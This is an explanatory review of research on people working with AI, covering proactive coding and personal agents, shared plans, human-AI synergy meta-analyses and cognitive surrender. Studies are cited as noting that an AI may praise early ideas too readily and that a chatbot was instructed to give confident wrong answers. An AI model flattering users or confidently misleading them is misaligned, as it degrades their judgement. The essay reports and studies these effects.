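Programmers naturally pause when they commit, which means saving a finished piece of code to the project's history. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested whether this is a good moment to interrupt. They added a feature to a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of them work, and 15 professional developers used it for five days on their ordinary projects. The feature offered advice on code quality after a commit, after an ambiguous request, and after the developer rejected one of the AI's edits. The developer could open, dismiss or ignore the advice.

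Developers opened 52 per cent of the 155 offers that followed a commit and 46 per cent of the 35 that followed an ambiguous request. They opened 31 per cent of the 39 offers that followed a rejected edit and dismissed 62 per cent. One developer said the offers after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues conclude that people are more receptive at the boundaries between tasks. This is plausible, but advice after a rejected edit also comes from a system that has just got something wrong, so a developer might not want it even if it came later.

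The developers took 45 seconds on average to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant started the exchange, and 101 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a gain in efficiency. Developers may also have asked for help with harder problems, or looked less closely at advice they hadn't asked for. Less scrutiny would be a concern because only 27 per cent of participants rated the suggestions as reliable, although 66 per cent said the feature helped them finish tasks faster.

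People don't necessarily feel less in control when an AI helps without being asked. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compares help that arrived when participants pressed a button with help that arrived on a timer. Both groups reported similar levels of control. The timer group could choose how often the AI stepped in and how many steps it took, and some of them liked that help arrived when they were stuck. People may therefore not mind an AI acting unprompted if they have decided in advance how often it acts and how much it does.

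Good timing also depends on more than whether someone is free. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) summarises design research which found that people's receptiveness depends on what they are doing, what the message contains and who sent it. The planner is easy to interrupt while she waits for the kettle, but she may still not want to hear about depot costs. Writers in the study *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) called the timing good when a suggestion matched what they were trying to do at that moment. They found suggestions unobtrusive when they appeared as a small icon at the side and faded if ignored. They were also more hesitant to let the AI carry out suggestions meant to make them think.

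The wording of a question affects how much it burdens the user. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that uses sensor data, 20 participants preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons. They often found it an unnecessary interruption to be asked whether they needed help. If the agent asks the planner "Do you need help with the timetable?", she has to work out what it is offering. If it asks "The hospital wants a bus after ten; shall I add one?", she learns something even if she says no. In Horvitz's terms, the second question has a higher utility when the user doesn't have the goal, so the agent can justify asking it at a lower probability that she does.

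### Shared goals and shared plans

An agent can interrupt at the right moment and still have misunderstood the task. To work well together, the planner and the agent need a shared understanding of the goal. As coactive design requires, each must also be able to roughly predict and redirect what the other does. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) calls building shared understanding "grounding" and correcting misunderstandings "repair". In what it calls weak collaboration, a person and an AI exchange many messages, but the person does most of the repair. For example, if the demand estimate looks too low, the planner has to discover that the agent left out cash passengers, explain why they matter and redirect the agent.

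Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI*, studied 122 conversations that 49 students on a network science course had with AI. In four increasingly difficult assignments, the students had to get a language model to generate a dataset with a given structure, such as a network of 30 to 50 points in which one is more central than any other. The researchers labelled what each student prompt did. About 89 per cent gave an instruction, 84 per cent specified a detail of the network and 39 per cent supplied context. Students disagreed with the AI in 21 per cent of prompts and agreed in 5 per cent. After disagreeing, they mostly added specifications or gave another instruction.

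Saqr and colleagues call this pattern "instruct, serve, repeat". The students gave orders, the AI complied, and the two rarely discussed the problem. Harder assignments did not significantly change the mix of prompts. The kinds of prompts students used explained almost none of the variation in their grades. The researchers conclude that current language models are followers rather than partners, partly because developers train them to follow instructions. The researchers suggest building models that ask follow-up questions or take a set role such as planner.

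The study is better evidence about the students than about the AI, because the researchers labelled only the students' prompts. The assignment also lent itself to orders, since a student who needs a network of 40 points has little to negotiate. People may behave differently when the stakes are higher. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 249,834 real conversations, also found that people mostly led the work, but that they engaged more actively with the AI's output as the stakes rose. High-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long as those about passing matters.

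A plan that both sides can see and edit would give them something definite to discuss. In *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, Wang and Lu argue that current AI systems lack a lasting record of what the work is for and how its parts fit together. Users therefore become "human glue", repeating their aims to one tool after another. Their proposed record would hold the current goal and assumptions, the order of the steps, the available methods, the working materials, and notes on what should change. Suppose the council decides halfway through the month that the new bus must also serve the railway station. Instead of leaving the old goal in an earlier chat message, the planner would change it in the record. She and the agent could then see which steps to redo.

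Wang and Lu's proposal is theoretical, but simpler shared plans already exist. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that writes its plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit the steps, and the agent starts only once she accepts them. One hoped-for benefit is that she can then watch the work less closely. That is safe only if the plan includes the decisions that matter. The planner can't tell from a step like "estimate demand", for example, whom the agent will count.

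In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a shared plan in Microsoft Excel with 24 regular spreadsheet users. Each person did two similar tasks, such as building a household budget and a personal schedule. The agent started work immediately on one task, but for the other it first asked questions and then showed a plan of up to seven steps. Users could edit the plan directly or run only part of it. If they skipped a question, the agent could make an assumption and state it in the plan.

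| | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Requirements stated after seeing the agent's edits | 14% | 41% |
| Average turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The finished spreadsheets were similar, but participants preferred working with the plan on nearly every measure. More of them also said the version without a plan was the one that steered them towards its own goals.

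Participants seem to have used the questions more than the plan itself. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 44 per cent of the requirements they stated in this version came in those answers. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, although 14 spoke well of being able to. Each task took only about ten minutes, too short for a plan to go out of date, so the study can't show whether an editable plan helps over a month. Kumar and colleagues also note that they showed participants the plan's controls beforehand, which may have influenced the ratings. They work for Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel.

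### Personal agents that start work unasked

In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI each released a personal agent that can take the initiative across a user's daily life. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September for people aged 18 and over. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that a user gives Muse a goal, such as setting up a business, and helps to shape a plan. Muse then continues by itself and can fill in forms or negotiate for the user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) adds that it also suggests ideas without being asked. Schenck (2026) writes in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that a second agent, Sentinel, helps to check that Muse doesn't do anything online that the user hasn't approved.

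OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, three weeks later. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a dot "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the user's connected apps. It does this with read-only tools, so it can't change anything while it looks. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

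Some people like this. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) writes that she was one of the biggest sceptics about such agents until she set up a dot on her phone. Without further requests from her, it began sending notifications about things it had spotted, and these "honestly amazed" her. This is one technology reporter's account, and most of what the public knows about how these agents behave still comes from the companies that make them.

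Horvitz's calculation helps explain why an agent would search all the time. Suppose unwanted background reading barely bothers the user, so that its utility is 0.95 instead of 0. With the other numbers from the timetable example, the agent should start searching whenever the chance that she wants the result is above about 8 per cent. But the calculation includes only effects on the user, not on the residents who wrote to the planner about missed hospital appointments and never agreed to let an AI agent read their letters.

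Someone who makes a request consents to one task. When the planner asks for passenger totals, she knows roughly what the software will read and why. When she connects her email to an always-on agent, she gives permission once, before she or anyone else knows what it will find or propose. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot may do by itself and can pause it at any time. In company workspaces, however, dots are available unless an administrator opts out, so an employer can make part of the decision before its staff consider it. Approval also tends to come late. By the time the user approves the refund request, her dot has already gone through her purchases.

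The agent also influences what its user pays attention to. A person whose assistant only answers requests has to think of each question herself, which is tiring but leaves her in control of the agenda. An always-on agent decides for her what to look into and what to tell her about. She can't easily judge what it left out, because she sees only the notifications it sends. Suppose the hospital emails the planner every week, while the college's students complain to each other at the bus stop. An agent that reads her inbox every night will find plenty of reasons for the hospital line and almost none for the college line, so she may start each morning with another reason for the hospital line.

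## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

Suppose a planner and an AI each forecast whether a proposed stop will attract at least 50 passengers a day, and the city later counts the passengers. The planner is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. When the planner sees the AI's forecast before making her own, she is right 75 per cent of the time. The advice helps her, but the city would get more accurate forecasts by using the AI's alone.

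Human augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, while synergy means that the two together do better than either would alone. The planner's forecasts are a case of augmentation without synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that augmentation is a sensible test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If the council must have a human planner's judgement, it only needs to know whether the AI improves that judgement. But people who praise human-AI teams usually assume synergy, since without it they could just use whichever of the two is better.

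Experiments measure performance in accuracy, minutes or ratings, so researchers need a common unit to pool their results. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individual scores typically lie from the average), with a small correction for small samples. If planners working alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and planners with AI average 65, *g* is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average planner with AI outscores about 69 per cent of planners without it. In a test of synergy, a negative *g* means the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

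### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have pooled the evidence twice. Their 2024 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many experiments) covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. Their 2026 analysis, in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The two sets of experiments barely overlap. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how precise each average is.

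| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effects from 106 experiments | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| Augmentation | *g* = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy | *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effects |

AI usually helps people do better, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The confidence intervals for synergy overlap, so we can't conclude that this shortfall has grown, but switching to generative AI hasn't removed it.

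Results varied widely around the averages. In the 2024 data, the combination beat both parties when people alone outperformed the AI alone (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In one team's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and people with the AI's help with 69 per cent. In identifying birds in pictures, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This skill matters in their data because in over 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

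The kind of task mattered too. In the 2024 data, combinations lost on tasks where people chose from fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to gain on tasks where people created something (*g* = 0.19), but there were too few such results to rule out chance. This may be because people had more to contribute when creating things. In the 2026 data, the AI alone clearly outperformed people on decisions, but the two were about equal at creating things.

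Combinations in the 2026 data also showed greater augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and synergy (*p* = 0.031) when the person and the AI handled different subtasks. Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if dividing the work had no effect. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these results as exploratory. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The results for AI explanations are another reason for caution, since explanations were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 data but made no significant difference in the 2024 data.

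There are other reasons not to apply the averages directly to a planning office. Over 90 per cent of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments, not chance. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and those may be unusual. Excluding eight outliers among them shrank the synergy figure to −0.20, which is still a loss. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their successes. The estimates don't cover long-term outcomes such as whether people kept their skills. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it lags behind the models people now use.

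AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis. They searched for papers, judged which were eligible and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat this as new studies appear. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI auditor from a different company reviewed samples of the agents' decisions and agreed with 90 per cent of those about abstracts and 83 per cent of those about full papers. It also found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from 30 papers. These results are reassuring, but the researchers acknowledge that models from different companies may still make similar errors.

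### Why joint work often loses to the AI alone

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows why synergy is hard to reach. Suppose the planner reviews the AI's yes-or-no forecasts. The AI is right with probability *p*. She keeps a share *r* of its right answers and corrects a share *s* of its wrong ones, so the joint answer is right with probability *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*. This is better than the AI alone only if:

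(1 − *p*)*s* > *p*(1 − *r*)

The left side is the mistakes she corrects, and the right side is the correct answers she spoils.

If the AI's forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.8) and the planner keeps 90 per cent of the right ones (*r* = 0.9), then out of 100 forecasts the AI gets 80 right and she spoils 8 of them. To do better than the AI alone, she must correct more than 8 of its 20 mistakes, so *s*, the share of mistakes she corrects, must exceed 0.4. If the AI improves to *p* = 0.95 and *r* stays the same, she spoils 9.5 correct forecasts per 100 but has only 5 mistakes to correct, so the pair can't do better than the AI alone. Even if she corrected every mistake, she would have to keep about 95 per cent of the AI's right answers to match it.

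A person and an AI can get better results together even as synergy disappears. Suppose a city planner corrects half of the AI's mistakes but also wrongly overrides a tenth of its correct answers. When the AI's own accuracy rises from 80 to 95 per cent, their joint accuracy rises from 82 to 88 per cent. A city that compares the planner only with her own past results would see steady progress and miss that the AI alone would now be 7 points more accurate.

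Full synergy also requires the pair to beat the planner alone, which is the harder half of the test when she is better than the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general condition for both halves. For each party, the final decisions must correct more of that party's wrong answers than they spoil right ones. For the AI, this is the inequality above. The proof makes no assumptions about how people reason or how they combine the two opinions.

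They then examined seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and made a final decision. The shares in this table are calculated from the counts they report.

| Task | AI right (*p*) | Right answers kept (*r*) | Wrong answers corrected (*s*) | *s* needed to beat the AI | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | 80% | 66% | 81% | No |
| Heart traces | 70% | 83% | 29% | 40% | No |
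| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 89% | 86% | 39% | Yes |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 83% | 84% | 49% | 82% | No |
| Endoscopy: small bowel inflammation | 81% | 90% | 39% | 42% | No |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 80% | 90% | 63% | 41% | Yes |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 73% | 95% | 42% | 15% | Yes |

The small bowel data nearly match the planner's first example, and the clinicians narrowly missed the threshold. All three cases of synergy occurred on tasks where clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, which fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis.

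In the four failures, clinicians seem to have lost mainly by rejecting correct advice from the AI. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in their knee-scan data, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their own answer in 238 of 284 cases, and they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in only 21 of 223. In the other three failures, too, clinicians who started out wrong rejected correct advice more often than they took it. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made them reluctant to change it, and in five of the seven datasets the AI was simulated. People who see the AI's answer first may instead accept too many of its mistakes.

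### Dividing the task

The inequality applies when the person reviews the AI's answer to the same question. If the planner and the AI do different parts of the task, she doesn't have to find the AI's mistakes in order to add something. Suppose the case for a route needs a correct demand forecast and a correct judgement of whether buses can use the streets. If errors in one part are unrelated to errors in the other, the chance that the whole case is right is the product of the two:

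| Who does what | Forecast right | Streets right | Whole case right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does both | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Planner does both | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| AI forecasts, planner judges the streets | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

The AI is right about demand 95 per cent of the time, and a planner who reviewed its forecasts would probably introduce more errors than she corrected. She leaves them alone and judges the streets instead, and she and the AI together are more than 20 percentage points more accurate on the whole case than either would be alone. The planner and the AI have separate functions, unlike in the control-task experiment, where people and a system shared the function of generating options and did worse than either alone.

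The gain depends on each party being better at something. If the AI learned to judge streets with 95 per cent accuracy, it would get the whole case right about 90 per cent of the time alone, and leaving the streets to the planner would make the result worse. She might still have good reasons to judge them herself, such as knowing her city or being able to answer the council's questions, but accuracy would no longer be one. Someone also has to know which party is better at each task, and this changes whenever the developer releases a new model.

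Direct evidence for dividing tasks is still limited. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average synergy was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rule out chance. The association in the 2026 data is also positive.

Software can also allocate work between a person and an AI case by case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a method in which a language model splits a question into subtasks, answers each one and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. People answer the subtasks rated below 0.8, and the model combines everything into a final answer. The planner would spend her time on the subtasks the AI is least confident about, but she would probably not check a mistake the model was confident about. For example, the model could be confident in a forecast even if the data left out a group of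 passengers who pay cash.

### Errors that cancel out

A person and an AI can also do better together when they answer the same question, if they make different mistakes and neither has to judge the other's answer. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five language models released in 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

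A formula then combined the lists. It scored each diagnosis on a list as one divided by its rank, multiplied by a weight for how accurate that source had been on other cases, and added the scores across lists. Suppose a model with a weight of 1.2 ranks asthma first and heart failure third, while a physician with a weight of 1 lists only heart failure. Asthma scores 1.2 and heart failure scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so heart failure ranks first in the combined list.

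Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, and all five together outperformed 85 per cent of physicians, but adding one physician's list of diagnoses still improved every model's results. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, and a group of five physicians did so 55 to 65 per cent of the time. The models named 31 to 51 per cent of the diagnoses that an individual physician missed.

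The question was open-ended, and the medical vocabulary that Zöller and colleagues used contains more than 83,000 disorders, so two sources that are both wrong will often give different answers. When a physician and a model both erred, they were less likely to agree on a first choice than they were in general. Right answers therefore match more often than wrong ones and collect more points. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a second model is a weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests.

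This result is compatible with the negative average for synergy, because the physicians never saw the models' answers and so could not overrule a right one or adopt a wrong one. The gains may not last, since adding physicians helped the weakest model most and the strongest model least, and current models are much stronger than those of early 2024. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* quotes one of the researchers, Stefan Herzog, as saying "It's not about replacing humans with machines." The study supports this for the models it tested, but it can't show how much a physician adds to a much better one. The platform's editors also chose cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

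When only two answers are possible, two sources that are both wrong must agree, so errors can't scatter in this way. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a method for such questions called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. To use this method, the planner would write down her own forecast for a stop before opening the AI's, and ask a colleague to settle any difference.

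Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using over 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The tree was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When people disagreed with a correct AI, seeing its advice changed their minds only 34 per cent of the time, but an independent second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time.

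When the AI was wrong, the tree performed worse than people with advice. People with advice who disagreed with an incorrect AI rejected its answer 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the tree's second person. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. A hospital that worries most about rare, disastrous AI errors might therefore prefer giving people advice, even though it is less accurate overall. The tree also needs more staff, because the second person had to decide between 22 and 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

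Even when their judgements are independent, people working with a very accurate AI may not do better than the AI alone. Suppose both people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *p*, and all their errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is then *h*² + 2*ph*(1 − *h*). If *h* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.8, the tree is right about 83 per cent of the time and beats the AI. If *p* is 0.95, the tree is right only about 89 per cent of the time. When *h* is 0.7, the tree beats the AI only if *p* is below about 0.84. A more expert second person would raise that limit, and Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior staff.

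The independence assumption is often false as well. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and AI errors must be related for a combination to improve on both, and finds them surprisingly strict. Current models did not naturally meet them on a range of real forecasting problems, and prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had limited effect. Much of the planner's job is forecasting demand. If she and the AI both rely on the ticketing app, they will underestimate demand on the same streets, and their agreement will make the error look more trustworthy.

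### Teams working with generative AI

Most of these experiments involved short, separate questions with known answers. Workplace tasks are longer and usually have no answer key, so researchers ask experts to rate the product or see how it does in the market.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's report. Each person worked for 40 minutes with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o, without being told which. The agent could write text, choose images and send messages. The participants produced 11,024 advertisements.

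People paired with the agent produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than people paired with each other, but fewer per team. A human pair has two workers, so for every two advertisements it produced, a person with an agent produced about one and a half. An employer who pays only the people would still pay less per advertisement.

Independent raters scored text from human-AI teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from human-only teams, and images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' texts were also more similar to one another. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them about 4.9 million times, the two kinds of team did about equally well overall. People who delegated more to the agent got better text but not better images, so it might make sense to give the writing to the agent and the images to the person,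 though the experiment did not test that division. It also had no condition in which a person or the agent worked alone, so it can't measure augmentation or synergy.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the results without knowing who had used AI.

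| Who did the work | Quality compared with a person alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

This is good evidence of augmentation among experienced staff doing realistic work. A person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. AI also made up for some missing expertise. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it this difference largely disappeared. Once AI was involved, a second person added almost nothing to average quality. About 15 per cent of solutions from pairs with AI were in the top tenth, compared with 6 per cent for people alone. But the advantage of pairs with AI over pairs without it was small enough to be due to chance, both in the top tenth and on average.

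Dell'Acqua and colleagues see "unique synergy" in the combination of AI and human teamwork. Their experiment can't show synergy in the stricter sense of people and AI together doing better than either alone, because nobody gave the AI the same problems and submitted its answers unchanged. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text, so the AI alone might have done nearly as well. It might also have done much worse without the participants' knowledge of the business.

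People may have contributed most when choosing between ideas. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, while people and pairs who used AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have praised early ideas too readily, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not developed them alone. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because all five tended to be better. If the same holds for bus routes, the planner could have the AI propose routes, then choose between them with a colleague from another department before either asks the AI which it would choose.

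## Handing over judgement: facts, values and personal decisions

The clinicians in the diagnosis experiments committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they mostly kept it when they were wrong and the AI was right. Chatbot users often ask before they have formed an answer of their own. They are then more likely to skip the judgement altogether than to cling to a mistaken one.

### Offloading and surrender

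Cognitive offloading means handing a defined subtask to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning. A transit planner offloads when she has software add up the passengers at each stop, because she still decides which stops to compare and what the totals mean. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with little scrutiny. The planner surrenders if she asks an AI which route is better, reads "the hospital line" and copies that into her recommendation without checking it.

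*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on AI and mathematics study, finds that generative AI reduces what students retain. It uses the distinction to explain why calculators and search engines did not have the same effect. Students using the older tools still had to do the reasoning themselves. A chatbot accepts a sum or a whole problem through the same text box, so nothing on the screen shows the planner when she has moved from one to the other.

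*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduces the term "cognitive surrender". Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, and Shaw and Nave add a third system, the AI, which works outside the head. In offloading, a person still deliberates, using what the AI produces, whereas in surrender they never start deliberating. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible, since a person who defers to a system that is usually better will usually do better too. They worry that people may not know when or why they deferred.

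### What happens when the AI is wrong

To study surrender, Shaw and Nave used seven questions from a standard test, chosen because a quick answer and a careful answer to them differ. In a typical puzzle, a bus ticket and a map might cost £1.10 together, with the ticket costing £1 more than the map. Most people's first thought is that the map costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

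A third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy by giving some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right. All participants answered one question without the AI, for comparison.

| Share of questions answered correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
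| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone, although the AI was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

These results are good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but the share of people who surrendered is harder to establish. Shaw and Nave pool their experiments and count 73 per cent of the cases in which someone consulted a wrong AI as surrender, because the person gave the AI's answer. But the wrong answer was the intuitive one, and people working alone already got 54 per cent of the questions wrong. Accuracy fell from 45.8 per cent among people working alone to 31.5 per cent when the AI was wrong. If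 the wrong advice affected only those who opened the chat, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the questions where they did so. Many of the others who agreed with the AI would probably have made the same mistake alone. Some may also have checked the answer and missed the error, rather than accepting it without scrutiny.

With reward and feedback, people rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they saw instead of 20 per cent, and followed right answers slightly more often. However, they also did better without the AI, so wrong answers from the AI still left them about 19 points worse off than having no AI. The experiment combined the reward with the feedback, so we can't tell which one mattered. This is important for the planner because her director could reward accurate forecasts tomorrow, but she won't learn whether a forecast was right until the buses have run for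 months.

Time pressure made things worse in the second experiment, where half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. Among people under this limit who used the AI at least twice, accuracy was 71 per cent when the AI was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, while people who enjoy effortful thinking or scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

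A chatbot's humanlike cues may also contribute to surrender, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether they cause it.

### Saying "I don't know"

The participants in those experiments had to give an answer, but at work it is often better to admit ignorance. If a councillor asks how many residents without phones would use the new bus, the planner may have to say that nobody will know until the city surveys them.

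*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests this effect in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

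In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with saved AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The effect was similar when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without people asking for it, with the rate falling from 35 to 1 per cent. Across the conditions without payment, people with AI got 9 per cent of the questions right, compared with 28 per cent for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100, and people without it rated theirs at 30.

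Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for declining by typing "I don't know". Answering was therefore worthwhile on average only if they were more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, those without AI declined 41 per cent of the time and were right 27 per cent of the time, so they lost about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI declined 8 per cent of the time and were right 16 per cent of the time, so they lost about 36 cents. Payment made people consult the AI less, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right.

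Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. If they believed the AI was right nine times in ten, they had good reason to stop saying "I don't know". The fall in correct answers supports the argument better. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so some must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

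The researchers chose the questions to make the AI fail, and they acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of the six questions correctly, though all those tested failed on the hardest. Better models will give the planner fewer false numbers, but she will also have less reason to suspect the next false one. If she asks about residents without phones and gets "about 410 a week" to give the council, nothing in the answer will remind her that the survey never took place.

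### Losing track of one's own work

In these experiments, each question took about a minute. In a long project, a person who accepts one answer without checking it has to build on it, and then needs more help because she does not understand what she built.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada through a term-long team project. The teams designed and built a web application, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI, especially for writing code. The researchers surveyed the students three times and held group discussions with eight of the sixteen teams.

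Many students had never used the programming tools the project required and found the first deadlines very tight, so they turned to AI to get started. When the researchers asked whether they had let it make decisions about the system's architecture, they repeatedly said no. Yet one student had asked it which files the server side needed and what to put in them, which settles much of the architecture. The planner makes the same mistake if she reserves the important choices for herself and then asks the agent to "set up the comparison", because the comparison determines which passengers count.

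Later, some students had code they could neither explain nor fix. One discussion leader asked what they did with information from the AI that they couldn't check. One student said they would try to keep going, another said "Cross your fingers", and four more nodded. When they got stuck, some students asked a second AI model to check the first. Sometimes the second model fixed the fault, but the student still didn't understand it.

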